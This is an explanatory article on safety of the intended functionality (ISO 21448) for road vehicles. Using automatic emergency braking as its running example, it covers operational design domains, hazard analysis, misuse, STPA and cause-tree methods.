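# Safety of the intended function (SOTIF): showing that a system is safe when it works as designed

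## What safety of the intended function means

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) is a branch of road-vehicle safety engineering that deals with the harm a vehicle system can cause while working exactly as its developers built it. In these cases nothing has broken, but the sensors, the algorithms or the specification were not good enough for the situation on the road. Much of automotive safety engineering looks instead for faults, such as a dead sensor, a loose connector or a software bug. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) sets out the discipline in ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022).

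Automatic emergency braking (AEB), for example, monitors the road ahead with a camera, a radar or both, estimates whether a collision is coming, and brakes if the driver has not. It can cause harm in two ways, both of which *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* (2023) lists as hazards of the function. The car may brake for an object that is not there and be hit from behind. Or it may fail to stop before a real obstacle, for instance because thick fog hides a stationary car from the camera until too late. Both can happen without any fault in the camera, software or brakes.

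In March 2024 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into Honda Insight and Passport cars whose owners alleged hard braking with no apparent obstruction ahead. Honda knew of 412 reports that might relate to the allegation. Dealers' technicians could not reproduce the problem and told customers that they had experienced "normal AEB [automatic emergency braking] operation", as TFLcar reported in *NHTSA Intensifies Investigation Into Honda Insight, Passport Over Automatic Braking System Problem*. For two other Honda models, the CR-V and the Accord, NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024) counts 47 crashes and 93 injury incidents that may relate to unwanted braking. These are allegations, and they do not establish that the cars were free of faults. But if the technicians were right, there was nothing to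 repair, and the question was whether the cars' normal operation was safe enough.

### Why the older standard does not cover these cases

The ISO 26262 series is the established standard for the safety of car electronics. It covers functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions. As Koopman and Widen (2024) explain in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, the standard defines malfunctioning behaviour as a failure, or behaviour that is unintended "with respect to its design intent". An automatic emergency braking (AEB) controller that drops a brake command because its memory is corrupt departs from the design intent, so ISO 26262 applies. But an AEB system still follows its design intent when it correctly runs its detection software on a foggy image and correctly reports the result "no object".

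Koopman and Widen conclude that the older approach implicitly treats a perfect implementation of the design intent as safe. ISO (2022) agrees, writing in the introduction to ISO 21448 that its ISO 26262 series "assumes that the intended functionality is safe". The scope statement of ISO 26262's ninth part also excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, meaning how well they work when they have no faults.

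The boundary between the two standards is not sharp. A camera's weakness in fog could be called a systematic fault, since every car of the series has it. ISO acknowledges this but keeps the subjects separate because the countermeasures differ. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, place weaknesses of individual components under both standards, though they judge that ISO 26262 does not cover those of AI components thoroughly enough. A manufacturer of AEB runs both processes on the same car, because a radar fault and a misread road sign can produce the same needless stop. The SOTIF process can reuse the list of hazards from the functional safety work, but it does not use the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, the grade that determines how strict the measures against each hazard must be under ISO 26262.

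### From a weakness to an injury

ISO defines SOTIF as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies, either in the intended functionality or in its implementation. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, and it is unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in the context. The definition therefore allows some harm. An AEB system that brakes for no reason once over a very long distance may still meet it. A later section derives the acceptance criterion, which sets how long that distance must be.

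A functional insufficiency is a weakness in either a system's specification or its performance. For example, a car at 100 km/h that can brake at 8 m/s² needs about 48 metres to stop, ignoring any delay before the brakes act. If its AEB system first detects a stationary car at 40 metres, it hits that car at about 41 km/h. If the engineers asked for a detection range of only 40 metres, the requirement was wrong and needs to be improved. This is an insufficiency of specification. If they asked for 60 metres, and the camera manages this in clear air but only 40 metres in fog, the requirement was sound but the technology didn't meet it. This is a performance insufficiency, and it calls for a better sensor or a limit on use.

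Such a limit belongs to the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions under which the system is supposed to function. An ODD can specify road types, times of day and weather, as well as conditions of the vehicle, such as its speed. With the same brakes, a detection range of 40 metres is enough at speeds up to about 91 km/h, so a developer who cannot improve the camera could restrict the speed at which the function operates in fog.

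Neither kind of weakness hurts anyone by itself. ISO describes a chain of cause and effect, which runs as follows in the fog case:

1. **Functional insufficiency.** In fog the camera cannot pick out a car beyond 40 metres. The weakness is there on sunny days too, without effect.
2. **Triggering condition.** The car drives into fog and a stationary vehicle stands ahead. These conditions activate the weakness, and the detection software reports no object. ISO calls such a wrong result from a single component an output insufficiency.
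3. **Hazardous behaviour.** The vehicle as a whole does not brake when it should.
4. **A situation that nobody brings under control.** Missing brake force is dangerous only where there is something to hit. Here there is, and the combination is a hazardous event. The driver could still brake, or the other car could move off, but neither happens in time.
5. **Harm.** The collision injures someone.

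The needless stop follows the same sequence but begins differently. In ISO's example, an AEB system on a highway misclassifies a road sign as a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is the system's poor classification, the triggering condition is the circumstances that make the sign look like a vehicle, and the hazardous behaviour is the braking. Harm follows if the driver of a car close behind cannot stop in time.

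Because of this chain, engineers must distinguish the conditions that trigger the wrong behaviour from those that turn it into an injury. Czarnecki and Kuwajima classify a few ordinary conditions this way. An obstacle's colour may affect whether a camera detects it but does not affect the force of a crash. Road friction affects the outcome but not the camera image. The obstacle's presence matters to both the wrong behaviour and the injury.

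The two sets can also be statistically linked, and ISO 21448 requires engineers to take the link into account, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) point out in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. In an invented example, fog is present for 1% of driving time and a stationary queue blocks the lane for 0.1% of driving time. If the two were independent, a car would meet both together for one hour in 100,000. If queues are ten times as common in fog as they are on average, it would meet both for one hour in 10,000. An engineer who multiplied the two averages would then understate the exposure by a factor of ten.

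Researchers have found two weak points in the model. The first is how it handles errors that persist over time. If a camera misses a car in one frame and finds it in the next, slightly harder braking makes up for the delay, but a run of misses may leave no room to recover. Czarnecki and Kuwajima argue that the standard's basic model cannot describe such sequences, and they extend it to cover them. The second weak point is that some definitions are circular. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that functional insufficiency and triggering condition are both explained through hazardous behaviour, which can only be explained through them. ISO 21448 also does not explicitly define "hazardous event", which can be read in two ways.

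The circularity causes practical problems when a team starts counting hazardous events. Two teams could record different numbers of hazardous stops from the same test drive because one counts brief braking and the other does not. A team can avoid the circularity by setting physical thresholds in advance, such as a deceleration and a duration above which unwanted braking counts as hazardous. ISO's note on acceptance criteria allows for such parameters.

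### The four scenario areas

In SOTIF, a scenario is a sequence of scenes with the actions and events that link them. For example, a car enters fog, a queue of traffic comes into view, and the driver looks up. ISO sorts the scenarios relevant to a function by whether they cause hazardous behaviour and whether the developers know about them.

| Area | Scenarios | AEB example | What engineers do |
|---|---|---|---|
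| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A stationary car on a clear day, for which the system brakes in time | Check that later design changes do not spoil the result |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A stationary car in fog, which tests have shown the camera detects too late | Evaluate the risk and change the design |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A sign on a certain bend that looks like a vehicle, on a road no test car has driven | Search for such cases and show that the remaining ones are rare enough |
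| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | An unusual trailer that the system would handle well, though nobody has tried | Nothing specific; a test would move it to area 1 |

The goal is to shrink areas 2 and 3. Discovering a scenario moves it from area 3 to area 2, which doesn't make any driver safer by itself. A design change can then move it to area 1, but the same change can make other scenarios unsafe. For example, an AEB system adjusted to react to weaker evidence of an obstacle will detect more cars in fog, but will probably also brake more often for shadows and signs.

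The areas represent numbers of scenarios, and Reichenbächer and colleagues stress that an area's size does not directly measure risk. A single scenario that occurs daily and ends in a high-speed crash can add more risk than a thousand that are rare or mild. The areas are also hard to measure. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), ISO 21448 offers no metric for the number of hazardous scenarios or their probability. It instead suggests 16 methods for evaluating residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all safety measures are in place.

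Evidence about that risk comes from verification and validation. Verification checks the system against its requirements, for example whether the camera detects a car at 60 metres in a specified density of fog. Validation is the wider test of whether engineers can be sufficiently confident that the function will meet its acceptance criteria in real use. A system can pass verification and fail validation if the requirements left something out. Engineers can evaluate known scenarios one by one, but they have to rely on statistics for unknown ones because they can't write tests for situations nobody has thought of.

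### What the standard covers

ISO 21448 applies to functions that depend on a correct picture of their surroundings and build that picture from complex sensors and algorithms. ISO includes emergency intervention systems, such as automatic emergency braking (AEB), and driving automation from Level 1 to Level 5. The engineering association SAE defines the levels, which run from a single assistance function, with the driver doing the rest, to a car that drives itself everywhere. The standard excludes mopeds. It also excludes functions such as airbags and stability control, for which the industry already has trusted methods.

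Other standards cover several causes of harm. ISO 26262 covers hardware and software faults, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers attacks on the vehicle's computers. Injuries caused directly by a technology, such as eye damage from a laser scanner, have their own standards.

SOTIF covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, such as a driver switching on a motorway function in a city or falling asleep while supervising one. The manufacturer is therefore responsible for anticipating ordinary carelessness. SOTIF excludes feature abuse, which is a deliberate act that clearly violates the intended use. ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of using a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel.

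Koopman and Widen think the definitions are too narrow for cars without drivers. San Francisco's emergency responders reported at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, a count that later rose to 74. Many of these cars had hit nobody, but some had blocked a fire crew by stopping when they could not handle the situation safely. A method focused mainly on crashes can miss such harm. Koopman and Widen also ask who keeps a driverless car inside its ODD. A human driver is expected to stay off an icy road, but an automated system has to recognise the limit itself and respond safely when conditions change without warning. Both objections matter less for AEB, because a driver is at the wheel.

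### The activities as a loop

ISO describes its SOTIF standard as a general argument framework with guidance on measures. It contains no single test that a car passes or fails. A manufacturer shows conformity by meeting the objectives in each clause and documenting the evidence. Clauses 5 to 13 arrange that work in a cycle.

The cycle begins with a description of the function, its ODD and its design, including known limits (Clause 5). Engineers then identify the hazards, judge how severe each would be and how well people could control it, and set the acceptance criteria (Clause 6). For AEB, the hazards include braking for no reason and not braking when needed. If a hazard could cause injury and people could not reliably control it, the engineers look for the insufficiencies and triggering conditions, such as fog, that could lead to it, and estimate how likely they are to do so (Clause 7).

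If the estimated risk is too high, the team modifies the function (Clause 8). It might add a radar, restrict the operating speed, hand control back to the driver or make misuse harder. The new design then goes back to Clause 5, because an added sensor has its own weaknesses. If the estimated risk is acceptable, the team plans its verification and validation (Clause 9), tests the known scenarios (Clause 10) and looks for unknown ones (Clause 11). If any of these steps gives a bad result, the team returns to Clause 8. Once the results are acceptable, the team judges whether the evidence as a whole supports release (Clause 12).

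The cycle continues after release. Before release, the manufacturer must have defined a process for monitoring vehicles in the field (Clause 13). Reichenbächer and colleagues list the events that can reopen the risk evaluation: the discovery of a previously unidentified hazard or triggering condition, or a change in the environment or the traffic rules on which the analysis relied. For example, a new road sign design that AEB systems mistake for a vehicle would be sufficient reason to reopen the evaluation.

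### From the first edition to the second

ISO first published the method in January 2019 as a specification, ISO/PAS 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. It was meant for emergency braking and similar interventions, and for driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2. Developers of more automated vehicles could also consult it, but ISO warned that they might need additional measures.

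The full standard replaced it in June 2022 and is 181 pages long. ISO extended the scope to all levels of driving automation, reworked the definitions to clarify the hazard model and added Clause 13 on the operation phase. Under that clause, a manufacturer's duties continue for as long as the function is in use. According to the 2022 text, perception errors and unexpected decisions are particularly relevant to machine learning, a subject covered in more detail in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800.

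A second edition is under way. DIN, the German standards institute, dates the start of the project to 14 October 2025, and ISO moved it to the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, well before the draft on which national bodies vote. The project entry repeats the 2022 scope and exclusions and lists no planned revisions, so the 2022 edition remains the one to work from. ISO 26262 is also under revision, and comments on a working draft of its ninth part closed in March 2026. Because both standards are being revised at the same time, the committee could still change how they distinguish a fault from an insufficiency.

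## Specifying the function, where it may operate and what could go wrong

The SOTIF cycle starts with a specification, because nobody can test whether an automatic emergency braking (AEB) system brakes too late until its developers have written down when it should brake. The first version of the standard, since withdrawn, lists what belongs in the specification (ISO, 2019). One part describes the function: its goals, when it switches on and off, how much authority it has over the vehicle, and how it depends on the driver, other road users and the weather. The other part describes the system that carries out the function: its sensors, controllers and actuators, its known limitations with a countermeasure for each, its warnings, and what it still does when part of it is unavailable.

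For the running example, a short specification with invented figures could look like this:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | Avoid hitting a vehicle ahead in the same lane, or reduce the impact speed, when the driver has not braked |
| Active | Driving forward at 10 to 100 km/h, unless the driver switches it off |
| Authority | Braking at up to 8 m/s²; the driver can override it with the accelerator |
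| Sensor and algorithm | One camera and a trained vehicle detector; the brakes act 0.3 seconds after detection |
| Required performance | Detect a stationary car at 60 metres in clear air |
| ODD | Paved roads, day and night; up to 100 km/h in dry, clear conditions, 80 km/h in fog, 80 km/h on wet roads |
| Known limits | Detection range falls to 40 metres in fog; low sun can blind the camera; some signs resemble vehicles |
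| Driver's role | Drives, watches the road and brakes at all times |
| Fallback | If the camera is blocked or blinded, AEB switches off and warns the driver, who drives on without it |

In dry, clear conditions, the car can stop from 100 km/h within the 60 metres. It travels a little over 8 metres before the brakes act and another 48 while braking, about 57 in total.

The list of known limits needs the most upkeep, because each pass through the SOTIF cycle can add to it. ISO singles out wrong results that a component gives with high confidence, since designers can set the system to ignore low-confidence results. In one example, a detector recognises a person on a skateboard as a pedestrian, then rejects the object because it is moving too fast for a pedestrian. The countermeasure is a braking system with its own sensing and processing.

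Missing requirements are harder to find than weak sensors. If nobody thought to include an uncommon road sign in the requirements, testing against them will not reveal the omission. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that ISO 21448 has guidelines for identifying performance insufficiencies but refers to no method for identifying insufficiencies of specification, and it proposes one.

### How engineers write down an ODD

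A test engineer could not use the ODD row above as it stands, because it doesn't define how thick the fog or how wet the road may be. ISO 34503 (2023), the international standard for describing an ODD, requires an objective measure for every attribute. It groups the attributes into scenery (such as roads and junctions), environmental conditions (such as weather and light) and dynamic elements (traffic and the vehicle itself). Statements in the ODD then include a condition, exclude it or make it depend on another. If a system can handle only light rain, its ODD should specify rain below 2.5 mm per hour, because "rain" alone would include heavy rain. *PAS 1883* (2025), from the British standards body BSI, gives further examples and guidance on the grammar.

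In April 2025, the standards association ASAM released version 1.0.0 of OpenODD, a machine-readable counterpart (ASAM, 2025). Engineers can write an ODD as a spreadsheet or in a text format called YAML and translate one into the other. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025) explains OpenODD's two modes. In restrictive mode, anything the author leaves out is outside the ODD, and in permissive mode it is inside. If the AEB description never mentions tunnels, the developer has promised that the system works in them under permissive mode but not under restrictive mode.

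ISO 34503 is mainly for Levels 3 and 4, where the system does the driving. SAE places automatic emergency braking (AEB) at Level 0 because it intervenes only for a moment, and ISO 21448's table of levels lists the operational design domain (ODD) for Level 0 as "not applicable". A developer can still use ISO 34503's format to describe an ODD for AEB, but the limits then have a different meaning, because AEB does not choose the car's speed and cannot stop a driver from entering fog at 110 km/h. The limits mark where the promised performance ends, and the specification must also state what AEB does beyond them.

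### Conditions without consequences

The example ODD mistakenly allows the car to drive at 80 km/h on a wet road in fog. The mistake is easy to miss because that speed is safe in either condition alone. In fog, the car needs 38 metres to stop and can see 40. On a wet road, if the tyres allow only 5 m/s² of braking, it needs 56 metres and can see 60. On a wet road in fog, it needs 56 metres but can see only 40, so it would hit a stationary vehicle at about 46 km/h. The speed limit for the combination should be about 66 km/h.

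ISO 34503 allows authors to write such a rule, and one of its examples lowers the maximum speed from 70 to 40 km/h in rain. But authors cannot tell from a list of conditions alone that the rule is necessary. Someone also has to record that fog shortens the detection range and that water lengthens the braking distance.

*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) describes the general problem that an operational design domain (ODD) defines where a system may operate, but not what it must demonstrably do there. The paper lists 21 driving behaviours, including emergency braking, and proposes an "ODD sensitivity" field to record how conditions change the requirements for each. For a lane change, the minimum gap grows in rain, at night and in fog. The entry doesn't specify how much the gap grows, so a developer would still have to measure this.

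Two other proposals start from measurements. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) derives ODD statements from an object detector's observed reliability. One statement prohibits using the detector on city streets on clear nights if visibility matches a pattern in which it proved unreliable. *When and How Severely* (2026) proposes two numbers per scenario for AI driving models. The first is the level of disturbance at which the model's error first exceeds a set limit, and the second is how often the resulting failures are severe. Passing another vehicle and responding to a stop signal had the same threshold, but failures at the stop signal were far more serious. An ODD that recorded only the threshold would not show this difference. For AEB, the simplest improvement would be to add the expected detection range and braking force to each weather entry.

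### Finding the hazards

Once they have a specification, engineers ask how the vehicle's behaviour could injure someone, leaving aside for now what might cause that behaviour. Czarnecki and Kuwajima use Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), in which a team applies guide words such as "no", "less" and "more" to each intended behaviour. For AEB, the guide words and the question of timing lead to three main hazardous behaviours:

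- **Unintended braking.** The car brakes hard for a sign, and the driver behind runs into it. Occupants can also fall. Braking much harder than necessary creates similar hazards.
- **Missed braking.** The car does not react to a stationary vehicle and hits it at full speed unless the driver acts. Braking too weakly is a milder form.
- **Late braking.** The detector sees the vehicle at 60 metres, but the algorithm waits another half second for confirmation. At 100 km/h the car then hits the vehicle at about 47 km/h.

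These behaviours have to be analysed together. Developers add a confirmation delay to prevent unintended braking, so removing it to correct late braking may bring the unintended braking back. The analysis also extends beyond the ODD, according to the summary of ISO 21448 in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025). It therefore includes unintended braking at 120 km/h, even though the example function should be inactive at that speed.

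The team then screens the list by rating each hazard's severity from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (fatal injuries) and its controllability from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). The team can drop a hazardous behaviour only if every hazard it can cause is rated S0 or C0. Betschinske and colleagues explain that unintended braking stays in the analysis because it can cause rear-end collisions. The team could drop a pulse of braking that drivers behind barely notice.

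Missed braking stays in the analysis. AEB acts only when the driver has not braked, so the team cannot assume that an attentive driver will brake instead.

### Why there is no integrity level

ISO 26262 also uses severity and controllability, but adds exposure, rated up to E4, for how often the driving situation occurs. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) gives a shortcut for combining the three ratings. If they add up to 10, the hazardous event receives the strictest Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL), D. Sums of 9, 8 and 7 give C, B and A. If the sum is 6 or less, or any rating is zero, ordinary quality management is enough.

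SOTIF screening leaves exposure out, which matters for rare conditions. *Triggering Conditions Analysis and Use Case for Validation of ADAS/ADS Functions* rates three kinds of weather for a driverless test robot with AEB:

| Condition | Effect | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy snow | Shorter sensor range | S2 | E1 | C3 | 6 |
| Heavy fog | False objects | S1 | E2 | C3 | 6 |
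| Heavy rain | Longer braking distance | S2 | E1 | C3 | 6 |

If these were faults with the same ratings, none would receive an ASIL. Under SOTIF, all three remain in the analysis, and the paper proposes a design measure for each, such as adding radar to counter the effects of snow.

A more basic reason for doing without an ASIL is that the stricter software reviews it calls for will not help a camera see through fog. SOTIF depends on how often the weakness leads to harm. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises the separation of the two frameworks. Teams have to keep two sets of analyses consistent. ISO 21448 is also vague about how to turn a risk limit for the whole vehicle into a requirement for one component, whereas an ASIL at least gives a camera supplier a grade to work to.

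### Misuse and feature abuse

The hazard analysis has to cover people misusing the function. ISO distinguishes two kinds of misuse by where they occur in the chain of events from weakness to injury.

Direct misuse can help cause the hazardous behaviour itself. For example, a driver may use a motorway function in a city, where it misses a stop sign. Mode confusion, in which the driver believes a function is on when it is off, can also lead directly to a hazard. Designers can prevent some direct misuse. For example, if people might use automatic parking with a large object sticking out of the boot, designers can disable the function until the boot is closed.

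Indirect misuse leaves the system's behaviour unchanged but makes the outcome worse. A driver who reads messages because automatic emergency braking is on is less likely to brake when the camera misses a car, although the reading does not cause the miss. ISO describes a motorway assistant that steers wrongly while its driver is inattentive. The harm usually involves two functional insufficiencies, one that produces the wrong steering and one that prevents the driver-monitoring camera from detecting the inattention.

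The standard excludes feature abuse, such as putting a fake hand on the steering wheel. This exclusion is broader in the 2022 version than in the 2019 version, which excluded "deliberate system alterations".

Excluding abuse is reasonable as a limit on responsibility, since no manufacturer can design against every saboteur, but it works less well for estimating risk. Suppose attentive drivers correct 99% of a steering assistant's errors, while drivers who have fooled the hands-on sensor correct only half and account for 2% of driving time. Of 10,000 errors, attentive drivers would leave 98 uncorrected and the others 100. An analysis that excluded abuse would miss about half of the uncorrected errors, including those that injure people in other cars.

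The figures are invented, but regulators have held a manufacturer to account for drivers' predictable behaviour. Tesla recalled its Autopilot driver assistance in December 2023 after an investigation into collisions with emergency vehicles, which covered at least 14 crashes, 15 injuries and one death. Koopman and Widen trace the recall to weak enforcement of driver attention and of the ODD, rather than to one reproducible defect. That case mainly concerned inattention, which SOTIF covers. But a sensor that accepts a fake hand may also accept a knee resting on the wheel, which is ordinary carelessness. A manufacturer that knows a trick is common should therefore include it in the risk estimate and improve the sensor, even though ISO 21448 does not require this.

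### Harm outside the ODD and harm without a crash

Koopman and Widen have a more basic objection to the framework. They consider a safety claim limited to a defined environment inadequate because a driverless car has to enforce its own ODD. If the training images contain too few people in yellow clothing, the system may fail to recognise a construction worker directing traffic, and it could not detect this problem by checking its ODD.

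Koopman and Widen also reject risk reduction as the only measure of safety. In one hypothetical case, automation halves total road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 20 of every 100 people killed were pedestrians before, 40 of every 50 would be pedestrians afterward, which many people would find unacceptable. They therefore define safety as meeting a set of constraints, of which an acceptable overall risk is only one. Other constraints could limit the harm to particular groups or forbid a car to roll through stop signs. Their definition of loss includes damage to property and to society, so a robotaxi blocking a fire engine counts as a loss even if nobody can show that a person was hurt.

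The best reply to the objection about the operational design domain (ODD) is that existing standards already address situations outside it. ISO 21448 treats switching on a system outside its ODD as direct misuse, and its hazard analysis also covers hazards outside the ODD. ISO 34503 states that no practical ODD will cover everything a vehicle meets. It calls for fallback manoeuvres when the vehicle leaves the ODD, and for tests at and beyond the boundary. This answers much of the objection when the car can measure the limiting condition, such as rainfall. It does not help with the worker in yellow, because a monitor can only check conditions that someone has listed.

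One argument for leaving harm without a crash out of SOTIF is that a discipline needs a boundary. Engineers can estimate how often automatic emergency braking responds to a sign, but they can't estimate every effect of a robotaxi fleet on a city. Koopman and Widen agree that designers cannot assess all such effects in advance, so they prefer rules of conduct, such as leaving the traffic lane when a fire engine approaches with its siren on. They also accept that ISO 26262 might keep narrower terms, provided these do not hinder teams that use the broader ones. SOTIF can therefore keep its focus on injuries, as long as nobody presents a successful SOTIF argument as proof that a driverless car is safe in every respect.

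One of Koopman and Widen's points also applies to AEB. The function mostly benefits people in the car that has it and the car in front, while the driver behind bears much of the risk of needless braking. A specification that followed their reasoning would set a separate limit on needless braking, so that a manufacturer could not use collisions avoided in front of the car to justify injuries behind it.

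## Finding the weaknesses, the conditions that expose them, and changing the design

The hazard analysis gives engineers a list of dangerous behaviours, such as braking for no reason or braking too late. They then have to work out what weaknesses in the design could cause each one, and under which conditions. ISO calls the weaknesses "potential functional insufficiencies" and the conditions "potential triggering conditions" until someone has established that they can contribute to harm.

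### Searching from the sensor to the brake

ISO 21448 models a vehicle as sensing its surroundings, planning a response and acting on it. Engineers look for weaknesses in the sensors, the planning algorithms and the actuators, and then consider misuse. In automatic emergency braking (AEB), the sensing part includes the windscreen, whose optical properties can spoil the camera's image, and the mounting, which can make a sensor vibrate if it is badly placed. A planning algorithm might assume that the road runs straight and brake for a car parked on the outside of a bend. In the acting part, a wet road limits what the brakes can do.

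A checklist of wrong outputs helps with this search. Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) list 16 types in *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*. Those that matter most for AEB are a missed object, a ghost object, a wrong position or size, a wrong classification and a wrongly predicted path. In their simulations, an overloaded graphics processor was also a triggering condition, because it could drop a video frame and cause the system to miss objects. A junction crowded with road users could have the same effect in a car.

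The list draws on a study by Fu and colleagues, who classified more than 2,500 disengagements, the occasions when a test car leaves automated mode, from the reports that companies filed with California's Department of Motor Vehicles for 2021. Such insufficiencies caused about five times as many disengagements as faults did. *The Safety Shell* (Hanselaar, Silvas and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact shares as 69% insufficiencies and 14% faults, citing an earlier version of the study. The two papers share several authors, so the second is not an independent confirmation.

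The ratio is probably right in direction but imprecise. The companies wrote the reports themselves, in varying detail and often ambiguously. Fu and colleagues counted a fault only where a report clearly stated one, which may have put unclear cases in the other group. The reports also describe disengagements rather than accidents, and the cars were prototypes with test drivers, not production cars with AEB. The researchers also watched 32 public videos of nine brands of automated car, a little over ten hours in all. They found 71 scenarios with a wrong output and judged 62 of them safety-critical, meaning a collision or a dangerous situation could have followed if the driver had not stepped in or others had behaved differently.

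### A steel plate in the road

Engineers can search forwards from a condition, for example by asking what low sun would do to each component, or backwards from a hazardous behaviour. The following invented case works backwards. The developers of the example AEB have added a radar because it works in fog. Either sensor can trigger the brakes on its own, because otherwise the camera would overrule the radar in fog. On a clear day, the test car is travelling at 80 km/h on an empty road when it brakes hard at a steel plate that workers have laid over a trench.

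The brakes did what the controller commanded, so the team moves back to planning. The planner had received a report of a stationary object in the lane 40 metres ahead, and braking would have been correct if the object had been a real car. But only the radar had reported it. The developers had allowed the planner to accept radar-only objects because of fog, but they didn't restrict the rule to those conditions, which is an insufficiency of specification.

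The radar reported an obstacle because steel returns a strong echo and this radar measures height poorly. Its inability to distinguish a plate on the road surface from the back of a car is a performance insufficiency. The requirements also omitted objects that a car can safely drive over.

The triggering condition is the plate in the lane, perhaps together with something else, so the team repeats the drive with the plate wet, on a slope and at other speeds. ISO also distinguishes single-point insufficiencies, which lead to hazardous behaviour by themselves, from multiple-point ones, which do so only together with a weakness in another element. The radar's poor height measurement is single-point as long as the radar can trigger braking alone. It would become multiple-point if the camera also had to detect an obstacle before the car braked.

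### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Working back from an incident finds only causes of behaviour that somebody has already seen. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, instead looks for causes in a diagram of what controls what. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes STPA as modelling controllers, actuators, sensors, human operators and the environment, and covering both faults and insufficiencies.

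The analysts first name the losses and hazards, here an injury from a collision in front or behind. Then they draw the control structure. The AEB controller sends brake commands and receives feedback from the camera, the radar and the wheel-speed sensors. The driver is a second controller, who gives commands through the pedals and gets feedback from the view of the road and the warning light. Each controller acts on a model of the situation that may be wrong.

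Next, the analysts take each command and ask how it could be unsafe. STPA uses four standard possibilities:

| Unsafe control action | For the AEB brake command | A causal scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Not given when needed | No braking for a stationary car | Fog hides the car from the camera |
| Given when not needed | Braking in an empty lane | The radar reports a steel plate |
| Given too early or too late | Braking half a second late | The software waits for more images to confirm the object |
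| Ended too soon or kept up too long | The brakes release before the car has stopped | The startled driver hits the accelerator, and the controller takes this as an override |

In the last row, every component meets its requirements. The specification lets the driver override AEB with the accelerator, and nobody considered that a frightened driver may press the wrong pedal. The analysts would turn this scenario into a safety constraint, such as requiring that a brief press of the accelerator not release the brakes when a collision is imminent. That constraint needs its own analysis, because a driver trying to get off a railway crossing may have good reason to accelerate.

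STPA is good at finding such interactions, along with missing feedback and gaps in the specification. It can also identify cases where a driver believes AEB is on after a blinded camera has switched it off. It gives no rates, so a team cannot use it to learn whether the radar misreads one plate in ten or one in ten thousand. It also depends on the drawing. If the analysts leave out the driver of the car behind, they may never ask what that driver can see. STPA is not limited to cars, and a later section applies it to an AI coding agent.

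### Cause trees

A cause tree adds a way to calculate how causes combine. It is based on the fault tree, which has an undesired event at the top and its causes branching out below. An AND gate means that all the causes beneath it must occur together, and an OR gate means that any one is enough. The lowest entries in a fault tree are typically broken parts, while those in a cause tree for SOTIF are insufficiencies and triggering conditions.

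Suppose a car passes a steel plate every 1,000 km and its radar mistakes one plate in 500 for an obstacle (both figures are invented, as is the camera's below). A needless stop requires both events, so the fault tree's AND gate gives one stop per 500,000 km, or two per million. The camera also misreads a road sign once per million km. Either cause is enough, so the OR gate adds them to get three needless stops per million km. Improving the radar could prevent more of these stops than improving the camera, since two of the three would remain even if the camera read every sign correctly.

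Abbaspour and colleagues applied cause tree analysis to a Level 2 function that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable motorways. The hazard was that the function would switch on on an unsuitable road. The functional safety analysis assigned this hazard no integrity level because the driver remains responsible, but the SOTIF analysis rated it S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, which is enough to require an assessment of the remaining risk. The researchers used the tree to trace the hazard to a hidden learning problem in the perception software, and they added a requirement for diverse ways of sensing whether the car is inside its operational design domain (ODD).

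A cause tree contains only the causes someone has thought of. Multiplying the probabilities of causes also gives a misleading result if the team overlooks a link between them, such as the one between fog and traffic queues. An entry such as "camera misses the car" does not specify how long the camera misses it.

### Errors that add up over time

Czarnecki and Kuwajima account for the duration of errors. Their error model, STEAM, describes errors as sequences, and their analysis method, MoSAFE, builds a cause tree whose entries are patterns over time, such as "at least 19 missed images out of 150".

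In the worked example, a car travelling at 54 km/h approaches a stationary vehicle and brakes gently, at 1 m/s². With uninterrupted braking, it would stop five metres short of the vehicle after 15 seconds (150 time steps). Whenever the system fails to detect the vehicle, the car stops braking and may even accelerate. It must then brake harder later, up to its limit of 8 m/s². If the gaps in braking total less than about two seconds (19 steps), they cannot cause a crash. If they total more than 3.57 seconds, a crash of the worst severity class, S3, becomes possible.

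The timing of the gaps also matters. Two gaps of 1.9 and 2.1 seconds led to an impact at 22 km/h, and so did a single gap of 2.39 seconds at the worst moment. Czarnecki and Kuwajima therefore use the total gap time as a cautious bound. The car is safe below it whatever the timing, but may crash above it.

They then reason backwards, component by component. The planner brakes whenever the tracker reports the vehicle, so if it didn't brake for 19 steps, the tracker didn't report the vehicle in any of them. The tracker, which follows objects from image to image, fills short gaps in the detections and never adds gaps, so the detector must have missed the vehicle at least 19 times. Nobody can derive from a neural network's code which images it will misread, so they have to test the detector and estimate how often this pattern of misses occurs in each set of conditions, such as fog or darkness.

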